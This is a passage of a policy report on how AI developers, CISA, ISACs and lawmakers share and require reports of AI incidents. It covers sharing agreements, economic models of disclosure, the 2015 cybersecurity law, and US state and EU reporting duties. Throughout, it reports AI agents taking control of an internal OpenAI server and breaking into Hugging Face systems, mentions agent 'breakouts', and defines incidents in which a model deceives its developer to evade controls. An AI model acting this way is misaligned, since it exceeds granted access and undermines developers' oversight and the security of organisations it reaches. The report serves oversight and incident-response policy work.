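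The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's safety or security, such as a working jailbreak or a way to poison training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members may share indicators and information about suspected attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons, cyber attacks or autonomous action.

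Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes. If one company sends the others a jailbreak, they may add it to their tests, train their models to resist it, improve their monitoring, check their own systems for the same weakness or include it in their incident plans. They may also use what they receive for safety research and internal safety rules, but not to make a product more capable. The companies are competitors, so without these limits a sender would have to worry about giving a rival something useful for its business.

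The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow scope. It argues that under a vague mandate, companies may flood each other with material that lacks context, or the material may not reach the person who needs it because nobody had the job of receiving it. Tight categories let the Forum connect the teams that work on a particular risk. This is sensible, and the July incident gives some support to the concern about material not reaching the right person, since even within OpenAI, knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it.

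The same incident also exposes a weakness in the agreement, which uses "threats" to mean attacks on models. An attack by a model on another company fits better under capabilities of concern, but that category is for what a model could do and barely covers what it has just done. The permitted use for incident response concerns plans that companies draw up in advance. So the agreement seems better suited to preparation than to emergencies, although its categories would not have stopped OpenAI from telling the other five in early July that its agents had taken control of an internal server.

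It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. But OpenAI's public post led Anthropic, a fellow Forum member, to search its own tests, so any earlier warning through the Forum had not prompted that search. Late disclosure also seems to be common. The Reuters story *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published by CNA, reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

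The evidence that the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing works comes from the Forum itself. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts, which are requests in fields such as biology or cybersecurity that could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm. It produced datasets for testing those answers. Every member can run a shared collection of jailbreaks against its own models, so the exchange has plausibly led to repairs, but the Forum has not disclosed how many there were or how serious the flaws were.

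The best-documented exchange concerns a different problem, the copying of AI models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The companies suspect Chinese competitors of collecting answers from American models in breach of the terms of service.

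Developers have reason to share because someone copying a model can spread the requests over many accounts at several companies, so that no single account looks unusual. If one developer identifies the pattern and sends out the account details, the others can check for the same customer. The same steps could have connected OpenAI and Hugging Face, which suggests that the Forum's channel can carry specific indicators between rivals when those companies choose to use it that way.

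However, distillation only partly fits the purpose of the agreement, which the Forum described in 2025 as a way to manage key risks to national security and public safety. Copying may affect national security if it helps a foreign developer build a dangerous model without safeguards, but it also costs the three companies money. The case is therefore good evidence that they can share information quickly against a common commercial opponent, though it is weaker evidence that a member would report an embarrassing failure of its own.

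### CISA's playbook

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is CISA's body for planning cyber defence with companies, other agencies and foreign partners. Its AI playbook is open to a wider group than the Forum's agreement. It is intended for companies that develop, supply or use AI, and any organisation may e-mail a report even if it is not a partner. Hugging Face could have used the playbook on 16 July, and so could the hospital in the earlier example.

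CISA also acts on what it receives, whereas the Forum mainly passes information between members. CISA staff sort the report, check it and combine it with what they know from elsewhere. They remove the sender's identity, add context, and share the result with industry, other levels of government or foreign partners as far as the label allows. They may also warn other victims, help to disrupt the attacker's servers or offer the victim assistance. If several companies had reported the storage account, CISA could have noticed that the reports matched. This work most helps victims that do not know whom to warn, as Hugging Face did not.

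All sharing is voluntary, so CISA cannot require a developer to supply information missing from a report. The legal protection for senders covers AI information only if it counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure under a 2015 law. As of mid-November 2026, that law was due to expire in December.

The restriction on scope is more awkward. CISA excludes "AI safety topics", which it describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and asks organisations to handle those through their own procedures. An attack on Hugging Face by an unknown intruder is clearly cybersecurity. The events at OpenAI on 27 June are less clear, because the company's own agents were misusing its server with no outside attacker. An official could reasonably have called that a safety matter, yet it was part of the same chain of events as the Hugging Face attack and came two weeks earlier,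 when a warning could have done more good. The hospital would have had the same difficulty classifying its incident on the first day, before it knew whether someone had tampered with the agent. CISA could reduce the problem by accepting any report of unauthorised access and determining the cause later.

It's also uncertain how much weight the government now gives this channel. In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Its work overlaps heavily with CISA's, but Geller found no sign of CISA in the plans (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. Geller cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without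 CISA (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA already has the contacts, the checklist and a procedure for handling reports, which a new body would need time to build.

### The AI-ISAC and the dispute over it

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. It gave the job to CAISI, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses everywhere about threats such as malware that acts on its own or a flaw in a widely used model.

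The latest official statement on the centre's progress dates from February 2026, when Nick Andersen, who leads CISA's cybersecurity work, said that a draft memo outlining several options was circulating among the agencies, according to Nextgov. One open question was how to balance government and industry leadership. There is no sign that the centre has opened since. The government was still working on the basic rules 16 months after the plan. When the task force met on 12 November, its members discussed national standards for how developers should report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

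Two of the three bodies responsible for this work are also poorly placed to finish it. CISA is not on the task force. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

A company that looks for the AI-ISAC online may instead find a private body of the same name. This body operates from the Center for Space Education at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, under the International Association of Certified ISAOs (information sharing organisations that need not belong to one sector). The group announced a launch in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), three months after the government's plan, with two former Homeland Security officials as speakers. The announcement does not present any of the three government bodies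 as a founder. Infrastructure operators, agencies, companies and universities can join the private AI-ISAC. The shared name could do harm in an emergency if a victim sends its evidence to one body believing it has told the other.

IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should not build a new one for AI threats. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. The sector ISACs already discuss AI threats with their members and share intelligence with each other through a national council, and they know how a given threat affects their own industry. IT-ISAC adds that federal agencies can already send any intelligence they have about AI threats through channels that both sides trust.

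IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention. Still, its last point is hard to rebut, because as far as anyone can tell, the government's centre has shared no indicators, while the existing ISACs were available the whole time.

The comparison with phishing is less convincing because the company that hosts an AI model can look up a user's sessions and cut them off. No company runs phishing, so nobody can do this to a phisher. A bank's ISAC can warn other banks about a rogue agent, but the warning does more good if it also reaches the model's developer, and IT-ISAC does not explain how that would happen. Its argument also covers only attackers who use AI, not flaws in the models themselves or agents that cause damage with nobody directing them.

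This is a good reason to bring developers into the exchange, though that does not necessarily require another organisation. The Forum could agree to exchange indicators with the national council of ISACs, and it has said that it wants its arrangements to work with other sharing schemes. Such a link would probably be quicker to set up than a federal centre. Andersen worried about duplicating what companies already do, and wanted a design that would not leave industry feeling the need for "a separate, parallel group". That has partly happened already, since the Forum's members signed their agreement four months before the government announced its plan. A separate AI-ISAC would still be useful to developers outside the Forum if they could join on easy terms.

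### Who falls outside these channels

The Forum's six members train many of the most capable models, but many other companies are outside their information-sharing agreement. Hugging Face is not a member, so it could not have used the agreement to reach OpenAI in July. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. Smaller developers would be included later, if at all. They can e-mail CISA or ask to join its collaborative, but they would not receive the jailbreak collections that the large companies exchange. A small company may use the same safety methods as the large ones but have fewer people to find the flaws in them.

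Some developers of open-weight models, including Meta, take part in sharing threat intelligence. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, also includes makers of open models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. But when someone runs a downloaded model on machines they control, the developer has no account to close and no log to search, so an indicator such as an account name is useless to it. The companies renting out the computers and the organisations under attack can act, but they need a description of how the agent behaves. Most of them are not part of the Forum's exchange.

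Foreign developers have the least access to these channels. All the Forum's members belong to American companies, and the planned AI-ISAC is for American infrastructure. CISA may pass reports to international partners. This helps with allied governments but does little to reach a Chinese company such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. If an agent running on GLM-5.2 broke into a European hospital, none of these channels would give the hospital's investigators a contact at Z.ai. In the only publicly known exchange about Chinese developers, the American companies shared information to shut them out.

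## Why organisations share or withhold information

All the American channels are voluntary, so each company shares information only if it thinks doing so is worthwhile. Economists studied this decision in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up ISACs. Their models concern ordinary cyber security, but most of the reasons for withholding information also apply to AI companies.

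### What the economic models predict

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each want to protect one set of data. Spending on security lowers a firm's chance of a breach, though each extra dollar helps less than the last. If the other firm shares what it has learned, part of the other firm's spending helps too. Each firm tries to minimise its total expected cost:

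P(x, θy) × L + x

Here x is the firm's own spending and y is the other firm's. θ is the share of its knowledge that the other firm passes on, from 0 to 1. P is the probability of a breach and L is the loss if one happens.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 on their own, and each passes on half of what it learns. Each firm then cuts its spending to about $6.67 and gets the equivalent of $3.33 from the other, so it spends a third less and is exactly as safe as before.

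So sharing can save money without making anyone safer. In other versions of the model security improves, but in one numerical example it gets slightly worse. The firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains, because it saves more than the extra amount it expects to lose from breaches. This matters for AI because people outside the company may bear much of the harm. A developer that cut back its own testing because rivals shared jailbreaks with it could gain while its users became less safe.

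These results assume that somebody enforces the sharing. When Gordon and colleagues let the firms choose how much to share, the only stable outcome was that neither shared anything. If firm A shares more, firm B can spend less on its own security, and B then has less knowledge to pass back to A. Sharing breaks down even though the model leaves out the more obvious deterrents. In the model, sharing has no direct cost, nobody leaks the information, and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

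One proposed remedy is to charge each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then want to keep everyone's losses down. But the group would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk. AI companies have not agreed on how to count incidents, so an AI network is unlikely to be able to run such a scheme soon.

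*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two firms sell competing products, choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares news of its breaches risks a leak that drives customers away. But its sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product, so the rival can raise its price and the first firm faces weaker price competition. Under these assumptions, both firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when they are large and when their products are close substitutes.

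The big AI developers meet both conditions, and the Frontier Model Forum's members do share. But Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on customers reacting well. If sharing lowers demand for the rival's product instead, the firms share nothing. The model also assumes that a firm's first disclosures do little damage compared with what they bring in. That is reasonable for a collection of jailbreaks, since every developer's models have such flaws, but much less so for news that a company's own agents have taken over one of its servers. This suggests that developers will exchange routine technical findings and withhold news of their failures, which fits the little that is known about the Forum's exchange.

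### A worked example of repeated sharing

Companies have an added reason to share information when they deal with each other for years rather than just once.

Two developers can exchange findings every month. Each gains b from the other's information and loses c by sharing its own, and b is larger than c. If both share, each is better off by b − c. But in any one month, a developer avoids losing c by withholding its findings, whatever the other does, so if they could exchange findings only once, neither would share.

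Now suppose the exchange ends for good as soon as one company holds something back. Let w be the weight a company puts on next month compared with this month, from 0 to 1. The weight is low if the company is impatient or expects the exchange to end soon. Sharing every month is worth (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Holding back is worth b this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore pays if

(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

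With b = 10 and c = 4, a company shares only if the weight it puts on the next month is at least 0.4. If legal exposure raises c to 9, the weight has to be at least 0.9. For a company with a weight of 0.8, holding back is worth 10 in either case. Sharing is worth 30 when c is 4, so the company shares, but only 5 when c is 9, so it withholds. The information is equally useful in both cases, and both companies would still gain from a lasting exchange.

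This is the basic case for legal protection, which lowers c. A standing agreement also helps, by making companies more confident that sharing will continue next month.

Probably the most important omission from the example is that a company may not notice when its partner withholds something, because silence can also mean that nothing happened. In the case with c = 4 and a weight of 0.8, a company loses 24 (0.8 × 30) if the exchange ends. If its partner always found out what it withheld, it would share any incident that cost it less than 24 to disclose. If its partner discovered only half of what it withheld, the limit would fall to 12. If its partner discovered one in ten, the limit would be 2.4, which is less than the ordinary cost of sharing, and the exchange would collapse. AI developers may be closer to the last case. In early July 2026, other companies had no obvious way to discover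 that OpenAI's agents had taken control of a server inside OpenAI's own network.

Sharing information about an incident does a company the most harm when it has made a serious mistake, so companies are most tempted to hide the incidents that others most need to hear about. The benefits of sharing also depend on who takes part. A small developer may have little information to offer, which gives large developers less reason to include it.

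Finally, the example covers only partners who trade information, but many victims have nothing to trade. A sender who warns the supplier that received the hospital's patient records, or an organisation that a developer's agents have broken into, bears c and gets no b. Companies may still warn strangers because the law requires it, they fear later exposure, or they think it is right, but a sharing club gives them no extra reason to.

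### What goes into the cost

Legal risk is a major reason organisations withhold information. Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* (2025) lists the risks that American companies face when they share information without special legal protection. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting or disclosing electronic communications, and plaintiffs often use such laws to bring class actions over common online practices. Privacy laws may also apply if the material contains personal information. AI incidents increase these risks because the best evidence is often a chatbot transcript, which may include a customer's medical history and so reveal far more about them than a server address would.

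Organisations also worry about regulators. If the hospital warns a government agency about its agent, the warning could reach the authority that fines hospitals for losing patient records. Journalists or competitors could also use public-records requests to obtain what a company sends to an agency. A detailed AI incident report may describe how a company's safeguards work, and the company could lose trade-secret protection for those details if it discloses them carelessly.

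Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives some support for the suspicion that information sharing can be anticompetitive, since its firms share partly because sharing weakens price competition. AI developers would face little antitrust risk in exchanging the name of an attacker's account, but more if they jointly decided to delay their next models or refuse a particular customer.

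Reputation also affects whether organisations share information, and the risk to it depends partly on whether the recipient can keep the information confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases involving CERT, a federally funded centre that collects reports of software flaws. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, broke off relations with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's findings to third parties. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

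### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to reduce most of these drawbacks. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a technique for blocking an attack. The table lists its main protections, which are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

| Cost | Protection under the 2015 Act | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
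| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over sharing or receiving an indicator under the Act's rules | Claims over the incident itself |
| Regulatory penalties | Agencies may not use a shared indicator to regulate or punish lawful activity | Unlawful activity; agencies may also draw on indicators when writing cybersecurity rules |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other investigate or stop a threat | Price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans |
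| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the indicator | Disclosure that the law requires in a criminal prosecution |
| Trade secrets | Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege | Information sent to other companies, where the sender relies on restrictions it sets itself |
| Reputation | None directly | The company's standing with customers and investors |

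The first row matters most to AI developers, because the Act protects the message but not the conduct it describes. If OpenAI had sent Hugging Face a warning on 11 July, Hugging Face could not have sued over the warning, but it could still have sued over the break-in. The U.S. Code also lets federal agencies use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. A developer reporting what its own agents did therefore has more reason to consult its lawyers first than a company reporting an outside attacker, which has little to fear from this.

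A company's protection against lawsuits also depends on how it sends a report. If it sends an indicator to the federal government by e-mail, web form or automated feed, it has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, except for follow-up messages and messages to its own regulator. A developer that e-mailed its usual contact at CAISI, which is in a different department, might therefore lose this protection, even though CAISI knows more about AI models.

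The antitrust exemption may also not cover the Forum's best-known exchange, in which members reportedly shared information about customers suspected of copying their models. The U.S. Code's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Developers could argue that business customers are not consumers, or that large numbers of false accounts are more than a breach of terms. But if they agreed to shut out a customer, they would come close to the boycotts that the Act does not permit.

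The Act creates no duty to share information, or to warn anyone or act after receiving an indicator. Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies may not withhold their own indicators from a company because it contributes none. In terms of the worked example, the Act lowers c, but at least in exchanges with the government, it rules out the punishment that sustains repeated sharing, which is withholding information from those who don't share. A private group can still expel a member that receives information without sharing any.

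Much of the useful exchange between companies and government happens in meetings, where people discuss what the indicators mean. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and agencies hold these meetings without the public-access rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security ended it in March 2025. According to Health-ISAC, the department has since revived the exchange in a new form, but without the legal protection that industry wanted. A company can therefore have the 2015 Act's protection when it sends the government an account name, but feel less safe explaining in a meeting how it failed to notice the account for a month.

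### Whether the Act covers a failure with no attacker

The U.S. Code's definition of a cybersecurity threat covers actions taken using a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data, for example by exposing the data, altering it or making it unavailable. It does not require a human attacker or a hostile motive. Some kinds of threat indicator, such as reconnaissance, must be "malicious", but this requirement does not apply to a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability or the harm an incident caused.

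The Hugging Face intrusion probably meets this test. The agents tried to get into systems they had no permission to use, and the storage account was an attribute of that threat. The events inside OpenAI in early July probably meet it too, because the agents had taken control of a server through a flaw in its software. OpenAI could have described that flaw to others as a security vulnerability without deciding whether the agents counted as attackers.

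The Act's protection is less certain for the hospital. Its agent had permission to read files and send e-mail, and it attached the wrong file. The records lost their confidentiality, but an accident is hard to describe as an "unauthorized effort". The Act would almost certainly apply if someone had tampered with the agent. On the first day, when a warning would be most useful, the hospital does not know whether anyone did, so it cannot be sure that the Act protects it.

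A model that gives dangerous medical advice, or helps someone plan a biological attack, would normally fall outside the Act, because nobody's computers or data are under threat. Developers that share information about such failures have to rely on contracts like the Forum's agreement and on ordinary law. The Act therefore leaves out failures that are central to AI safety work, much as CISA's playbook excludes "AI safety topics". An explicit rule covering unintended harmful behaviour by AI systems would help, so long as it protected only the sharing of information and left victims free to sue.

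### The Act's repeated expiry

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025, just before the federal government shut down. The Act lapsed until late 2025, when Congress renewed it through 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). On 3 February 2026, after a second short lapse, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. The extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding bill in September extended the Act into December.

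As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, and that 35 business associations support this part of the bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address free speech, as the main obstacle to a long extension. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that congressional negotiators are discussing another stopgap that would fund the government into late March. Earlier stopgaps extended the Act, so this one may too.

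The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judges that the first lapse had only a limited effect on actual sharing, but gives no figures. If that is right, companies did not stop sharing as soon as the protection lapsed. But the Act still protected anything they had shared before it expired, and many probably expected Congress to renew it. A lapse of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if companies thought the protection had gone for good.

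Short renewals of the Act may harm new arrangements more than old ones, because a company deciding whether to build a system for sharing AI incidents has to plan years ahead but can count on the law for only a few days. Industry groups told the House in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws depended on the Act's protections and would be at risk without them. The groups were lobbying for the extension, but they attributed this view to the administration.

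Contracts can fill part of the gap. Mondaq (2026) suggests that companies unsure what the Act covers look for protection in Gold Eagle's participation terms, but notes that when the clearinghouse opened in July, the government had not explained what confidentiality it would offer. A contract also binds only the parties who sign it, so it cannot stop a customer from suing or exempt a document from a public-records law.

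### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best figures on how the 2015 Act works in practice come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a CISA service that government and companies use to exchange indicators in real time. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed the service every two years.

The service grew at first. DHS OIG (2022) found that in 2019 and 2020 the number of federal participants rose by more than 15% and the number of other participants by 13%, but that the information improved little. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". DHS OIG (2020) had already raised the problem and advised CISA to get participants to share more, finish upgrading the system and hire staff for training and outreach.

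Participants in CISA's automated threat-sharing service fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record. The inspector general attributed most of the fall in indicators to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that by September 2025 CISA was meeting the Act's requirements but had still not settled its plans for the service.

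The Act was in force throughout this period, so weaker legal protection cannot explain the fall. The figures fit the free-riding model in one respect. A few participants supplied most of the material while the rest mostly received it, and the service lost nearly all its volume mainly because one of its hundreds of participants left. CISA had no power to require participants to contribute in return for the government's indicators. But the agency that left did so because of security concerns, not to save effort, and neither economic model accounts for that.

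American organisations may not have shared less overall, even though sharing through AIS fell. The inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments reviewed the same two years and concluded that sharing had improved, according to MeriTalk. Mondaq reports that they found sharing adequate, with barriers remaining. Organisations could have moved to other channels. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, since AIS was sending out plenty in 2020, when recipients were complaining about quality.

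An AI network could depend on a few suppliers in the same way. If one of the Frontier Model Forum's largest members left its exchange, the others could lose much of the information they receive. It would also be more useful for the Forum to publish the number of flaws its members fixed because of shared reports than the number of reports they exchanged.

### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker Working Group formed in response to a single threat, whereas AIS tried to carry information about every kind. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Each day the infected machines generated a list of internet domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could take command of the machines by registering just one of those names.

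Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names. Security companies, Microsoft and the organisations that manage domain names then registered or blocked those names in advance. The early versions produced 250 names a day, but a version released in 2009 produced 50,000 a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains, so the group had to get registries around the world to help.

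The group's lessons-learned report, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, describes this blocking as the group's main success because it largely kept the malware's author from using the domain names to control the machines. In April 2009, the author still updated some machines through direct connections between them. The main failure was that millions of computers stayed infected, because their owners were outside the group and many did not know they had a problem. Members also complained that the government took information and gave little back.

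The conditions for sharing were unusually good. Everyone faced the same outside opponent and nobody in the group was to blame, so members had little to lose by sharing information. Anyone can look up whether a registry has blocked a domain name, so members could also check each other's work and easily tell if a partner was holding back.

The same approach could work against an AI agent that someone has released onto rented computers. Cloud providers, model hosts and the services the agent uses could divide up its accounts, and each could confirm that it had closed its share. This would work less well if the agent belonged to a member of the group, because that member would have a reason to delay. Cleanup would also remain difficult if thousands of businesses were running copies of a faulty open-weight model, since no group of large companies can update those copies.

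### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has had more success getting people to report their own mistakes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting safety reports from pilots and controllers, but many distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

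A pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA an account of it. Analysts may call the pilot to clarify details, then remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it learns of an unintentional violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

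Reporting protects the pilot, so c in the worked example can fall below zero, and people report even if they expect nothing back. Nobody can use the system to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report, and some do so mainly for the protection.

Gold Eagle has partly adopted the idea of a neutral recipient. It passes selected findings through Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre that must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies. This gives companies some assurance about where their information goes. But the institute handles software flaws and cannot promise that a regulator will waive a penalty.

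Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so a report about a missed instruction could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had lost control of a thousand agents during a cyber test. A confidential system for AI would work better for near misses at the many businesses that deploy agents, such as a hospital whose mail filter stopped an agent from sending out a file of patient records. For serious incidents at the largest developers, reporting would have to depend more on relief from penalties. Even in aviation, operators must report accidents to the authorities, whether or not anyone has also reported them to NASA.

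## Reports that the law requires

Voluntary sharing works worst for a developer's own serious failures, so lawmakers have begun to require developers to report them. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws, although two of the state laws do not take effect until January 2027.

The table compares five duties. The American columns are based on AGORA's online archive copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. The EU columns cover Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, and Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models. A voluntary Code of Practice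 sets out how providers of these general-purpose models can comply, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2025 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
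| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
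| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Who may see it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | European Commission; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | National authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement |
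| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set by national law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalties. All three laws also give developers 24 hours to warn the appropriate police or public safety agency of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

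None of the five duties requires a developer to warn an organisation if the developer's model has broken into its systems. They also would not require the hospital in the earlier example to report its leaked patient records to an authority. The hospital's agent, which orders surgical supplies, probably does not count as high-risk in the EU. Any requirement to report the leak would have to come from data-protection law.

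### The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems

The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules days before they were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the main obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

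Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and does not change other dates unless the amendments specifically address them. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* accordingly lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027 and that it has nothing to report before then. Reporting anyway would be the cautious choice, but an authority might struggle to punish a provider that did not report.

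Once the duty clearly applies, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. The deployer must tell the provider about the incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This gives the provider evidence that it cannot see from its own servers.

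The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This could conflict with containment if staff want to roll back a model or wipe a machine immediately. OpenAI's responders handled the same problem on 5 July by taking the package server offline but keeping its storage.

### The Hugging Face case under the American definition

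The three state laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied this definition to the July intrusion and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the conclusion would be the same under all three.

Three of the categories require actual harm:

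- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.

The July intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so none of these applies. Because of the injury requirement, if a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to tell any of the three states unless someone was later hurt or the harm was catastrophic. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition that covers theft of the weights even if it causes only loss of property, so a wider trigger for reports would not have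 been hard to draft.

The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

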